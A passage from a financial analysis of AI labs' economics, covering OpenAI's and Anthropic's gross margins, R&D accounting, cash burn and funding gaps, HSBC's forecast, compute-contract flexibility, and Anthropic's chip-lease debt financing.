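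OpenAI's monthly revenue reportedly first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Assuming smooth growth between those two points, they estimated revenue of $6.1 billion for the period. They compared this with costs of $4.3 billion for inference and related computing, $1.2 billion for staff, $0.5 billion for sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion for offices and administration. OpenAI therefore roughly broke even before paying for R&D and Microsoft's share of its revenue, which they put at about 20%.

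Assigning R&D to a single model is harder, because failed experiments and earlier models also contributed to GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues counted OpenAI's R&D spending between the release of o3 on 16 April and the launch of GPT-5, which was about $5.3 billion. Gross profit during GPT-5's four months as OpenAI's main model was $1.8 billion, about a third of that. At the same rate, it would have taken about a year to cover the R&D spending. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 sooner, partly because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

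The January version of the study put the gross margin at about 50%. Epoch AI lowered it to about 30% in March 2026, after new information raised its estimate of inference costs. A 50% margin implies inference costs of about $3 billion, compared with $4.3 billion in the revised version. Epoch AI also cut its marketing estimate, which had included the compute used to serve free users. This cut improves the operating result but doesn't affect gross margin, so the fall from 50% to 30% exaggerates how much estimated overall profitability worsened.

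The revised margin of 30% is also not independent evidence. Sevilla and colleagues calculated inference costs from a reported gross margin of 33% for all of 2025, assigned GPT-5's period a share of those costs in proportion to its revenue, and added a small amount for other computing. The result was therefore bound to be close to 33%. FutureSearch's *Is OpenAI Profitable?* (2024) nevertheless cites the 30% figure as an "independent estimate" in a review added in August 2026.

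OpenAI's audited accounts allow a better check. The table allocates to GPT-5's period the same share of the year's audited costs as that period had of the year's revenue. It also keeps Epoch AI's assumption that 35% of the year's R&D spending fell between April and August.

| GPT-5's period, $ billion | Epoch AI | From audited accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Inference, or cost of revenue | 4.3 | 3.5 |
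| Other costs except R&D | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Result before R&D | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Gross profit | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| R&D in the months before launch | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Gross profit and R&D are both higher in the audited figures, but GPT-5 still recovers only about 40% of its cost. The main weakness of the comparison is its arbitrary four-month window. Counting work on earlier reasoning models would make GPT-5 look worse, while assigning some of the R&D to later models would make it look better. When Epoch AI also included GPT-5.2's sales up to February 2026, gross profit rose to about $4 billion, but R&D rose to more than $7 billion.

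### OpenAI's gross margin under different definitions

OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a target of 46%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which describes internal documents seen by The Information. Inference costs quadrupled because demand exceeded expectations and OpenAI had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. The audited accounts seem to contradict this, since the margin calculated from their revenue and cost of revenue rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

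The two measures most likely differ because they count different costs. Inference for free ChatGPT users, for example, is a large cost that companies can classify in more than one way. Sevilla and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion serving paying users in 2025 and roughly $4 billion serving free ones.

| What counts as the cost of serving, OpenAI in 2025 | Cost, $ billion | Gross margin |
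|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users | 4.5 | 66% |
| Cost of revenue in the audited accounts | 7.5 | 43% |
| Inference for all users | 8.8 | 33% |
| Inference for all users plus a 20% revenue share | 11.4 | 13% |

OpenAI's operating loss for the year was $20.9 billion under all of these definitions. The Information reports that some AI start-ups also record part of their inference costs as marketing expenses, which raises their gross margin without changing their losses.

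It is unclear where OpenAI's accounts include the cost of inference for free users. Inference for paying users plus a 20% revenue share comes to $7.1 billion, close to the audited cost of revenue, which suggests that inference for free users is counted in the $5.7 billion of sales and marketing. But Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Microsoft received only 9% of OpenAI's sales and marketing spending, compared with 81% of its cost of revenue. For free users' inference to be counted in sales and marketing, OpenAI would have had to rent most of the machines for it from companies other than Microsoft.

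A forecaster needs to count the cost of inference for free users exactly once, and to project it from the number of free users and how much they use the service. Applying a margin based on paying customers to all of OpenAI's revenue would leave about $4 billion out of the 2025 costs.

How a lab accounts for a partner's revenue share also affects its gross margin. Suppose a lab makes a $100 sale through a cloud company that keeps $20, and inference costs $40. The lab's gross margin is 50% if it reports revenue net of the cloud's share, and 40% if it reports the full $100 and counts the share as a cost of revenue. If it reports the full $100 but books the share as marketing, as Anthropic does, the margin is 60%. Epoch AI leaves Microsoft's share out of its margin calculation for OpenAI because it sees the payment as a division of profits, not a cost of running models. That is sensible for judging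 AI models in general, but OpenAI still has to pay the money.

Whether a margin appears to be improving can also depend on the comparison period. 龙, in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, describes OpenAI's 39% gross margin in the first quarter of 2026 as an improvement on 33% a year earlier. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, describes the same 39% as a fall from 42% for all of 2025. Both are correct if the margin rose during 2025 and then fell.

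张 also warns that price cuts could reduce the margin further. In July, OpenAI cut the price of one version of GPT-5.6 by 20% and another by 80%. At a 39% margin, serving $1 of sales costs 61 cents, so cutting all prices by 20% would lower the margin to 24% unless costs also fell.

### Building a margin up from the cost of tokens

An outsider can also estimate a margin from the cost of running the machines, as FutureSearch did in 2024 for OpenAI's metered access. It estimated revenue of $41.3 million for June and worked out how many chips OpenAI needed to produce 530 billion tokens of output. Because traffic varies during the day and OpenAI needed room to grow, FutureSearch assumed the chips were busy only 38% of the time. Renting them would have cost about $10.2 million, for a gross margin of 75%. Price cuts in August lowered the estimated margin to 55%.

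Two years later, FutureSearch reviewed its own work and concluded that nobody could confirm or refute either margin, because OpenAI has never published its margin on metered access. FutureSearch had clearly been wrong to describe revenue from metered access as declining, since it rose from FutureSearch's estimate of about $500 million a year to roughly $3.3 billion in twelve months.

The review also found that the cost model didn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use to answer a question. The price and cost of a token had both fallen about as expected, but reasoning models use so many more tokens that the cost of an answer at the frontier rose. Customers billed by the token pay for the extra tokens, but subscribers don't, so the omission is most serious when the method is applied to ChatGPT.

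FutureSearch also cites The Information's reporting on OpenAI's "compute margin" on paying products, which rose from about 35% at the start of 2024 to 52% by December and near 70% in October 2025. This is consistent with the 66% for paying users in the table above. It also supports Altman's August 2025 statement to reporters that OpenAI was "profitable on inference", if free users are excluded. It doesn't show that OpenAI recovers its development costs.

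In *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, published on Where's Your Ed At, Zitron rejected Altman's claim. He thought staff, marketing, property and inference were more likely than training to explain the losses, because OpenAI would have had to spend as much on training in three months as in the previous six. The accounts he later published suggest that R&D spending did grow about that fast. It was reportedly $6.7 billion in the first half of 2025 and $19.2 billion for the whole year, so it averaged about $6.2 billion in each of the last two quarters. Some of that was researchers' pay, but $10.6 billion of the year's R&D spending went to Microsoft, and Zitron took that to be mostly for training.

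Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* goes further than Zitron and says that a lab effectively loses money every time someone sends a complex query. It also cites PitchBook's estimate that Anthropic's margin rose from −94% in 2024 to about 40% in 2025. A positive gross margin means that the average sale covers the cost of its inference, though Axios may still be right that labs lose money on heavy users of cheap subscriptions.

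### Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute

Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. That expense includes R&D compute as well as inference, so these ratios can't be converted into gross margins of 52% and 42%. Sacra warns that the ratio "does not establish a gross margin". A lab could improve it by halving its training budget, even if the cost of serving customers stayed the same.

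Estimating a gross margin requires an assumption about how much of the compute went to inference.

| Share of third-quarter compute used for inference | Inference, $ billion | Revenue left after inference |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (Epoch AI's estimate for 2025) | 3.9 | 77% |
| 60% | 5.9 | 65% |
| 80% | 7.9 | 53% |
| 100% | 9.9 | 42% |

The margin after compute is therefore at least 42%, but a full gross margin would also subtract customer support costs and possibly the cloud providers' share of sales.

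The ratio of revenue to compute spending is a stricter test than gross margin, though it is a poor measure of gross margin itself. A ratio above 1 means that current revenue covers all current compute spending, including spending on models that haven't yet generated revenue. Anthropic's ratio for the first nine months of the year rose from 0.58 in 2025 to 1.77 in 2026.

### Whether training is an investment or a running cost

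Amodei's per-model view treats training as an investment, like a factory whose cost a company spreads over its working life. OpenAI records R&D as a cost in the year it spends the money. The choice of method greatly affects reported costs while R&D spending is growing. If OpenAI had charged half of each year's R&D to that year and half to the next, its 2025 R&D cost would have been $13.5 billion instead of $19.2 billion, and its operating loss about $15 billion instead of $21 billion, with no change in the cash spent. Once R&D spending stopped growing, the two methods would give the same annual cost.

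Two years is a generous estimate of the useful life of a model that its maker replaces after four months. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses value very quickly, because a lab has to recover what it spent on a model before a rival or a successor makes it obsolete.

Many sceptics therefore reject the per-model view. They argue that a lab that stopped training would soon lose its customers, so it can't treat R&D as optional or wait for it to end. OpenAI's flat autumn suggests that customers switch readily. Compute contracts also run for years, as Kahn points out, so a lab that fell behind would keep paying for the machines. For these sceptics, the profit on an old model means little, and the test is whether gross profit covers R&D every year.

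Forecasts should count R&D as a continuing cost, but a lab can keep spending on it and still become profitable. Training a model costs the same whether a million people use it or a billion, so R&D spending can keep rising and still shrink as a share of revenue. A lab with a 65% gross margin that spends 150% of its revenue on R&D loses 85 cents per dollar of sales before other costs. If R&D falls to 40% of revenue, the lab has 25 cents per dollar left to cover those other costs.

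OpenAI's forecast from early 2026 depends on training spending falling as a share of revenue. The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, slightly more than the revenue it then expected in each year. The rest of its nearly $440 billion training plan averages about $114 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, which is about 40% of the $280 billion of revenue it forecast for 2030. OpenAI also expected gross margins of between 52% and 67% in the coming years.

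Competition limits how far a lab's R&D spending can shrink, because the lab has to keep up with rivals whose budgets are also growing. If investors stopped funding larger models across the whole industry, existing models would stay competitive for longer and have more time to earn back their cost, but a lab that cut back alone would not get this benefit.

### What the 2026 results show

Anthropic's spending on R&D compute has fallen relative to its revenue. Epoch AI estimates that this spending was about 90% of revenue in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's total compute spending was 58% of revenue, so the R&D portion must have been less than that.

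Anthropic's sales also now seem to pay for its earlier R&D. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the company's compute spending for the first half of the year. If 60% of that went to R&D, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, R&D compute cost $5.4 billion. If the split was the same in the third quarter, revenue that quarter exceeded inference costs by $13 billion, more than twice the first-half spending on R&D compute.

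The result holds even under the harsher assumption that all of Anthropic's third-quarter compute was inference and all of its second-quarter compute was R&D. The $7.1 billion left from third-quarter revenue after inference would still exceed the $5.6 billion of second-quarter R&D compute. These comparisons leave out researchers' pay and cloud providers' share of sales, so they are less strict than Epoch AI's test of GPT-5. They are still good evidence for Amodei's argument as it applies to Anthropic in 2026.

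OpenAI's results don't yet show that revenue covers the cost of serving and developing models. R&D fell from 211% of revenue in 2024 to 147% in 2025, but in the first quarter of 2026 it was $8.6 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion, or 151%. That was nearly four times the quarter's gross profit of $2.2 billion. The shortfall is large even after allowing for the delay between development and sales. If OpenAI kept its 39% gross margin in the third quarter, it made $3.9 billion of gross profit, less than half of its first-quarter R&D spending.

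金融界 reports that OpenAI's adjusted operating margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third, as revenue grew much faster than the loss. Sales have been flat since then, which makes it harder for R&D to keep shrinking as a share of revenue unless OpenAI holds down its spending.

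## Calculating cash burn and the funding gap

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss ran at about $42 billion a year in the middle two quarters of 2026, and the company expects to burn $45 billion of cash over the whole year. Operating loss and cash burn can differ by more than this, so a forecaster estimating how much money a lab must raise has to convert each year's operating result into cash and add up the yearly amounts.

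### From operating loss to cash burn

An operating loss counts a cost when the lab uses what it bought. Cash burn counts the payment when the money leaves the bank. This invented lab burns more than it loses, even though it pays some of its staff in shares:

| One year of an invented lab | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −10.0 |
| Share-based pay, a cost that uses no cash | +3.0 |
| Depreciation of equipment bought in earlier years | +1.0 |
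| Customers' payments for next year's usage | +1.5 |
| Payment for compute the lab will use next year | −4.0 |
| Supplier bills that fall due next year | +0.5 |
| Equipment bought this year | −3.0 |
| Free cash flow | −11.0 |

Over a long forecast, the effects of advance payments and unpaid bills on cash roughly cancel out, but a lab can still run out of money in a year when it makes a large prepayment. Share-based pay is an expense that doesn't use cash, even in later years, so a forecast that starts from the full operating loss overstates the burn every year. For OpenAI, the overstatement is about $10 billion a year at its third-quarter rate.

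Anthropic lost $1.3 billion on operations in the first nine months of 2026 but still brought in cash. Mowshowitz puts its first-half cash flow at $3.9 billion. Its adjusted third-quarter operating profit was about $2.5 billion, and the largest charge excluded from that figure was "non-cash", according to the prospectus as quoted by Rijo. If the other excluded charges also used no cash, and payment timing had no effect, operations brought in roughly $6 billion over the nine months.

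### A worked forecast

Suppose a lab has $40 billion of revenue and expects it to grow by 100%, 60%, 40% and 30% over the next four years. It has signed contracts for enough compute to serve that growth, and its other costs are 30% of revenue. In the lower half of the table, every growth rate is a quarter lower, at 75%, 45%, 30% and 22.5%, but the compute contracts are unchanged.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
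|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted compute, in both cases | 60 | 96 | 132 | 156 |
| **Growth as planned** | | | | |
| Revenue | 80 | 128 | 179 | 233 |
| Other costs | 24 | 38 | 54 | 70 |
| Free cash flow | −4 | −6 | −7 | +7 |
| Cumulative | −4 | −10 | −17 | −10 |
| **Growth a quarter slower** | | | | |
| Revenue | 70 | 102 | 132 | 162 |
| Other costs | 21 | 30 | 40 | 48 |
| Free cash flow | −11 | −25 | −40 | −43 |
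| Cumulative | −11 | −36 | −76 | −118 |

If growth goes to plan, the lab needs about $17 billion from investors and starts to generate cash in the fourth year. With slower growth, it has burned $118 billion after four years, and the burn is still rising. Revenue in the fourth year is only 31% lower, but the lab needs about seven times as much money. Over the four years, slower growth reduces revenue by $155 billion but costs by only $47 billion, because the compute bill doesn't shrink.

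A delay increases the cumulative shortfall even more than slower growth does. If the lab's revenue stays at $40 billion for a year and then follows the original plan, the shortfall reaches $145 billion.

### Amodei's argument about buying compute early

Dario Amodei has publicly made this argument about Anthropic at least twice. TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem* summarises his interview at the New York Times's DealBook conference in December 2025. He said data centres take about two years to build, so Anthropic was already betting on its early-2027 revenue. But his estimate of even the next year's revenue ranged from $20 billion to $50 billion. A lab loses customers to competitors if it buys too little compute, and may be unable to pay for it if it buys too much.

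Amodei gave the numbers two months later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of the year and $1 trillion at the end of 2027, so Anthropic could in theory order $1 trillion a year of compute to start then. If it placed that order and revenue were only $800 billion, Amodei said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company. Fortune (2026) reported the commitment as about $1 trillion, but Amodei put the whole obligation at $5 trillion because the contracts would run for five years.

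Revenue could fall much further short of the compute bill than in the $800 billion case. With fivefold growth, revenue would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the $1 trillion yearly compute bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion.

Anthropic's results in 2026 support both halves of the argument. Growing tenfold a year from $10 billion in January would have brought its run-rate to about $68 billion by the end of October, and Sacra estimated that it reached $80 billion. Anthropic had bought compute for less growth than that, and ended up metering its customers' usage and renting machines at a premium. But by Sacra's estimates, the run-rate grew only 23% in the three months to October. At that pace it would reach about $210 billion at the end of 2027, far too little to pay for $1 trillion a year of compute.

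Caution can cost a lab money, as the invented lab illustrates. Suppose it had ordered compute for the slower growth path, at the same ratio of compute to revenue as in its original plan, and that it can't serve more customers than its machines allow.

| | Demand grows as planned | Demand grows a quarter slower |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute ordered for the plan** | Shortfall $17 billion, fourth-year revenue $233 billion | Shortfall $118 billion, fourth-year revenue $162 billion |
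| **Compute ordered for slower growth** | Shortfall $13 billion, fourth-year revenue $162 billion | Shortfall $13 billion, fourth-year revenue $162 billion |

The cautious lab never needs more than about $13 billion. But if demand is strong, it gives up $71 billion of revenue in the fourth year, and most of the customers it can't serve presumably go to a rival. In practice, a lab can win some of them back by renting compute at short notice, as Anthropic did, and accepting a lower margin on those sales.

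Patel objected that Amodei's caution didn't fit his other beliefs. Amodei expected AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Such systems would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so Patel argued that Anthropic should have been buying all the compute it could get. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure how long customers would take to adopt it. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow after one year, two, or conceivably five. "If you're off by only a year, you destroy yourselves," he said. His answer is coherent, because a lab has to keep paying for its data centres while it waits for the revenue, even if its forecast eventually proves right.

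### Profit as a forecasting error

Amodei also argued that because a lab buys its compute before it knows demand, it makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. In his simplified example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute and plans to use half for research and half for inference. The inference half supports $150 billion of revenue. The table adds two cases in which demand falls 40% short of the forecast, and like his example it leaves out staff and other costs.

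| $ billion | Revenue | Compute for inference | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand as forecast | 150 | 50 | 50 | +50 |
| Demand 40% lower | 90 | 30 | 70 | −10 |
| Demand 40% higher | 210 | 70 | 30 | +110 |

A lab in the low-demand case trains better models than it planned, while one in the high-demand case makes a lot of money but has little compute left for research. Neither outcome is much evidence of whether the business is sound. Amodei therefore rejected the usual picture of a company that invests for years and then turns profitable at a single point. Anthropic had told investors to expect profits from 2028, but he said they could come in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. Anthropic did briefly make an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, when it was short of compute, but its adjusted margin fell in the next quarter as it rented more.

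The example assumes a wide margin for error. Revenue can fall a third below forecast before the lab loses money, because inference costs a third of what customers pay. Amodei called margins the "buffer" between buying too much compute and buying too little. The invented lab in the worked forecast has almost no buffer. For each dollar of first-year revenue, it spends 75 cents on compute and 30 cents on everything else, so it falls 5 cents short even if the forecast is correct.

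Sam Altman, by contrast, wrote on X in November 2025 that OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and that a shortage would hurt it more, according to *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025). The investor documents that Smith describes include almost $100 billion for backup data-centre capacity to meet unforeseen demand.

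Altman was right about how likely a shortage was for much of 2026, when Anthropic had one. OpenAI's flat autumn suggests the opposite, but two months is limited evidence. The two executives differ on the size of the harm partly because Amodei is thinking of bankruptcy and Altman of a smaller market share. Patel supported Altman's view by saying that a trillion dollars of compute is worth more than $300 billion if a competitor is buying a trillion. Amodei accepted that there was "some gain", but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

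Contracts also limit how quickly a lab can change course. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in the same month that the company could break even if it wanted to. Its audited accounts for 2025 don't quite support that. Without any R&D spending, OpenAI would still have had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion. It might have broken even in cash, since some of its costs were share-based pay, but only by giving up on new models and getting out of the contracts for the machines that train them.

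### HSBC's model of OpenAI

The best-known outside forecast of a funding gap came from HSBC in November 2025. Its analysts, led by Nicolas Cote-Colisson, concluded that OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030. They had updated their forecasts after OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon without also raising new capital. *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025) gives the bank's main totals, and ITdaily's *OpenAI Needs more than 200 Billion Dollars by 2030* lists many of its assumptions.

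| HSBC's assumptions and projections | |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in 2030 | About 3 billion |
| Share of users who pay | 10%, up from 5% |
| OpenAI's market share | 56%, down from 71% |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2030 | $213 billion |
| Contracted capacity | 36 GW, with a third in use by 2030 |
| Cloud and AI infrastructure costs, late 2025 to 2030 | $792 billion |

HSBC also assumed that companies selling language models would win part of the digital advertising market. It expected AI subscriptions to become as common as Microsoft 365 subscriptions. The market shares leave out Google's Gemini, a serious omission because Gemini is one of ChatGPT's main competitors.

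ITdaily reports that HSBC expected $129 billion of revenue from consumers and $386 billion from businesses, and attributes at least the first figure to OpenAI. The total, $515 billion, is far more than the $213 billion that Lichtenberg gives, so these figures are probably for the whole market. In that case, 56% of the consumer market would bring OpenAI about $72 billion, and the remaining $141 billion would be about 37% of the business market. With 300 million paying users, $72 billion is $240 a year each, or $20 a month, the price of an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. Some of the $72 billion would come from advertising, so the implied subscription price is somewhat lower.

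Sources also disagree about a data-centre rental bill of $620 billion. Lichtenberg's wording suggests a total, while ITdaily and Gizmodo give it as a yearly cost. It can't be the yearly cost before 2030, because all infrastructure costs for that period total $792 billion over about five years. But it makes sense as the yearly rent for all 36 GW, which would be about $17 billion per gigawatt, somewhat above what OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle. With a third of the capacity in use, the bill in 2030 would be about $207 billion, which matches the funding gap only by coincidence.

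HSBC got from cash burn to the gap by subtracting money that OpenAI already had or could count on:

| HSBC's funding gap to 2030 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cumulative cash burn | 282 |
| Cash reserve to keep in hand | +10 |
| Sale of shares in the chipmaker AMD | −26 |
| Undrawn debt | −24 |
| Available liquidity | −17.5 |
| Investment from Nvidia and other items (the remainder) | −17.5 |
| Funding gap | 207 |

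The bank named several ways to close the gap. If 20% of users paid instead of 10%, OpenAI would take in another $194 billion. Another 500 million users would add $36 billion. These must be totals over several years, because 300 million extra subscribers paying $240 a year would bring in only $72 billion annually. New subscribers also use compute, so the $194 billion, though almost as large as the gap, would not all go toward closing it. If serving them cost 40% of what they paid, doubling the paying share would reduce the gap by about $116 billion.

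OpenAI could also win more advertising or use each machine more efficiently. The gap is 26% of the infrastructure bill, so cutting that bill by about a quarter without losing revenue would close it. HSBC thought borrowing more might be the hardest option, because Oracle and Meta had just borrowed heavily for the same purpose and lenders were growing nervous. Even in HSBC's optimistic cases, OpenAI would need new capital after 2030.

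The funding gap probably depends most on the assumption that OpenAI takes all the compute on schedule. iTiger's *New AI Supercycle Emerges* reports that Cote-Colisson's team listed OpenAI's ability to adjust its purchases to actual demand among the factors that would determine the size of the gap. Most retellings of the $207 billion figure left out that caveat.

### OpenAI's $278 billion projection

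In the July 2026 presentation, which OpenAI prepared for a computing deal, it projected a cumulative cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, close to HSBC's forecast of $282 billion for nearly the same period. The two forecasts use different assumptions, however. OpenAI projected 64% more revenue in 2030 than HSBC did, and $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure. With HSBC's revenue forecast and OpenAI's compute forecast, the burn would be closer to $345 billion.

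The presentation's totals also imply a limit on OpenAI's other costs. If OpenAI spends $856 billion on compute and burns $278 billion, its revenue must exceed all other costs by $578 billion. If revenue grows smoothly from $36 billion to $350 billion, it totals about $760 billion over the five years, and other costs can take 24% of it. If revenue reaches $105 billion in 2027, as OpenAI now expects, the total is about $880 billion and other costs can take 34%. These costs took a much larger share of revenue than either in 2026, so the projection depends on revenue growing considerably faster than spending on staff and marketing.

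Stan points out that $278 billion was an improvement on the $305 billion OpenAI had projected in May, although its planned compute spending had risen since February. She attributes this to partners financing much of the construction. For example, if 5 GW of capacity opened at the start of 2029, buying it at $38 billion per gigawatt would cost OpenAI $190 billion before the end of 2030. Renting it at $13 billion per gigawatt per year would cost $130 billion by then. Renting therefore lowers the burn in a forecast that stops in 2030, but costs more in total over a five-year contract.

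### When the cash would run out

*Cash runway* is the time until a company has spent the money it has:

**Cash runway = cash in hand ÷ yearly cash burn**

OpenAI reportedly had $130 billion on its balance sheet in early December 2026. It expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, which would leave about $90 billion. If its total burn for 2026 to 2030 is still $278 billion, it will burn another $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. At that rate, the money would run out around the middle of 2029. If the burn after 2027 were 50% higher, the money would run out near the end of 2028.

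These dates could be too late, because some of the $130 billion may not be cash, and because a company has to raise money well before it runs out of cash. HSBC's $10 billion reserve would make the middle date about two months earlier. The extra burn in 2026 may also come on top of the $278 billion instead of being an early part of it. At $64 billion a year, the $20 billion that OpenAI has been trying to raise would last less than four months.

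Based on the July total, OpenAI expects to burn $233 billion from 2027 to 2030. Its cash in hand covers part of that, leaving a funding gap of about $103 billion that it still has to raise.

Runway in this sense can't be calculated for Anthropic while its operations bring in cash. A fairer comparison is how long each lab could pay its bills if revenue stopped growing. In the table, costs other than compute stay at their third-quarter level, excluding share-based pay and donation charges. For compute, Anthropic pays what it has already contracted to pay, and OpenAI's spending follows its July projection, growing by 64% a year.

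| If revenue stopped growing, $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | 68 | 50 |
| Yearly costs other than compute | 18 | about 34 |
| Compute in the next year | 71 | about 82 |
| Burn in the next year | 21 | about 66 |
| Yearly compute after that | 117 (average to 2030) | about 134 (2028) |
| Cash and available credit | about 228 | 130 |
| Money runs out | Late 2030 | Mid-2028 |

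Anthropic's $228 billion is the $146.6 billion of liquidity it had at the end of September plus the $81 billion it raised by listing. The result for OpenAI is rougher because its split between compute and other costs is an estimate. Replacing OpenAI's projected spending with the $750 billion it has reportedly committed would give it only a couple more months.

The test is harsh, since neither lab's revenue has fallen and Anthropic's was still growing in October. Anthropic's commitments are the larger of the two in total, but the test shows that they are a more distant danger than the headline figure of $900 billion suggests. They are still a danger, because Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than the company can get out of its contracts. In a prospectus passage that Kahn quotes, Anthropic says it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments.

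### What a lab could delay, resell or cancel

The worked forecast treats every compute contract as unavoidable, and so do many sceptical calculations that set a lab's total commitments against its current revenue. Real contracts leave some room. In the slow-growth case above, where the lab burns $118 billion over four years, a little flexibility changes the result a great deal:

| What the lab does with a quarter of its contracted compute | Cumulative burn after four years |
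|---|---|
| Pays for all of it | $118 billion |
| Resells it at half price from year 2 | $70 billion |
| Cancels it from year 3 | $46 billion |
| Cancels it from year 2 | $22 billion |

Anthropic could realistically cancel a quarter of its commitments, since about three-quarters are firm. It would still have enough machines, because its remaining compute per dollar of revenue would be close to what it had planned. Acting early matters most, because waiting a year to cancel costs $24 billion.

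A lab can most easily delay spending on equipment it hasn't ordered yet. Anthropic secures sites and power before chips, so it can hold an empty building for a while at much lower cost than a full one. Of its signed contracts, those with SpaceX would be the easiest to cancel. Many of its other conditional deals depend on the supplier and would help less in a slump.

The most obvious spending for OpenAI to cut is the almost $100 billion for backup capacity. If all of that spending were due before 2031 and OpenAI could cancel it, the projected burn of $278 billion would fall by more than a third. The terms are not public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI can cancel. Spending about 27% less on compute from 2028 to 2030 would eliminate the projected burn for those years if OpenAI lost no revenue as a result. That loss would be hard to avoid if the company needs the machines to reach $350 billion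 in revenue.

Under a take-or-pay contract, a lab must pay for compute even if it doesn't need it, so it can only resell the spare capacity or use it internally. SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, has shown that an AI company can rent machines to a rival, but SpaceX owns its machines, and a lab that leases them may need the owner's permission. The resale price would depend on why the lab had spare capacity. If its customers had moved to a competitor, that competitor would probably be short of compute and pay well. If customers everywhere were spending less on AI, every lab would be trying to resell capacity at once, and the lab might get less than half price.

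## Judging whether the money can be raised

OpenAI's projections imply that it must raise about $103 billion by 2030. Anthropic's operations currently bring in cash, but other companies have to raise the money to build and equip the data centres it has agreed to rent. Whether either plan is affordable depends on who supplies the money and on what terms.

### Four sources of money

A lab can pay for compute with cash it already has, money from selling new shares, or investments from its suppliers. It can also rent machines that another company borrows money to buy.

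Most of the cash the labs hold came from earlier share sales. Your AI Reference (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at $965 billion. A share sale leaves no debt to repay, but existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company. If OpenAI sold $103 billion of new shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the buyers would own about 8% of it. If the valuation were two-thirds lower and it had to raise twice as much, they would own about 33%. A lab can usually raise money if its owners accept a low enough price, but the price tends to fall when the lab needs more money.

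Suppliers have provided a sizeable minority of the money. Large cloud companies put in $15 billion of the $65 billion Anthropic raised, including $5 billion from Amazon, under earlier commitments, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026). Forlini also found potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon in Anthropic's prospectus. Broadcom's figure may include the chip deal described next.

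### The $34.5 billion chip loan

In November 2025, when its run-rate was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's August 2026 case study traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, all of it borrowed by other companies. The largest part pays for more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which Broadcom helps to design. The deal works like this:

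1. Anthropic commits to leasing the chips for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company set up for the deal, borrows $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that the asset manager Apollo runs.
3. The company draws the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, buys them and leases them to Anthropic. It expects to have drawn about $24 billion by summer 2027.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.
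5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers most of the lenders' remaining losses, up to $29 billion.

The lenders fall into three groups, or *tranches*, with different protection:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
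| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than B lenders do, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because A2 lenders are also repaid first. If that priority alone would have lowered their rate from 8.5% to 7%, Broadcom's support accounts for only the remaining 1.25 points, or $300 million a year.

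Even the upper limit assumes that investors, who lent $4.5 billion without support at 8.5%, would have lent nearly eight times as much at the same rate. They might have required a higher rate, in which case Broadcom's support was worth more than the comparison suggests.

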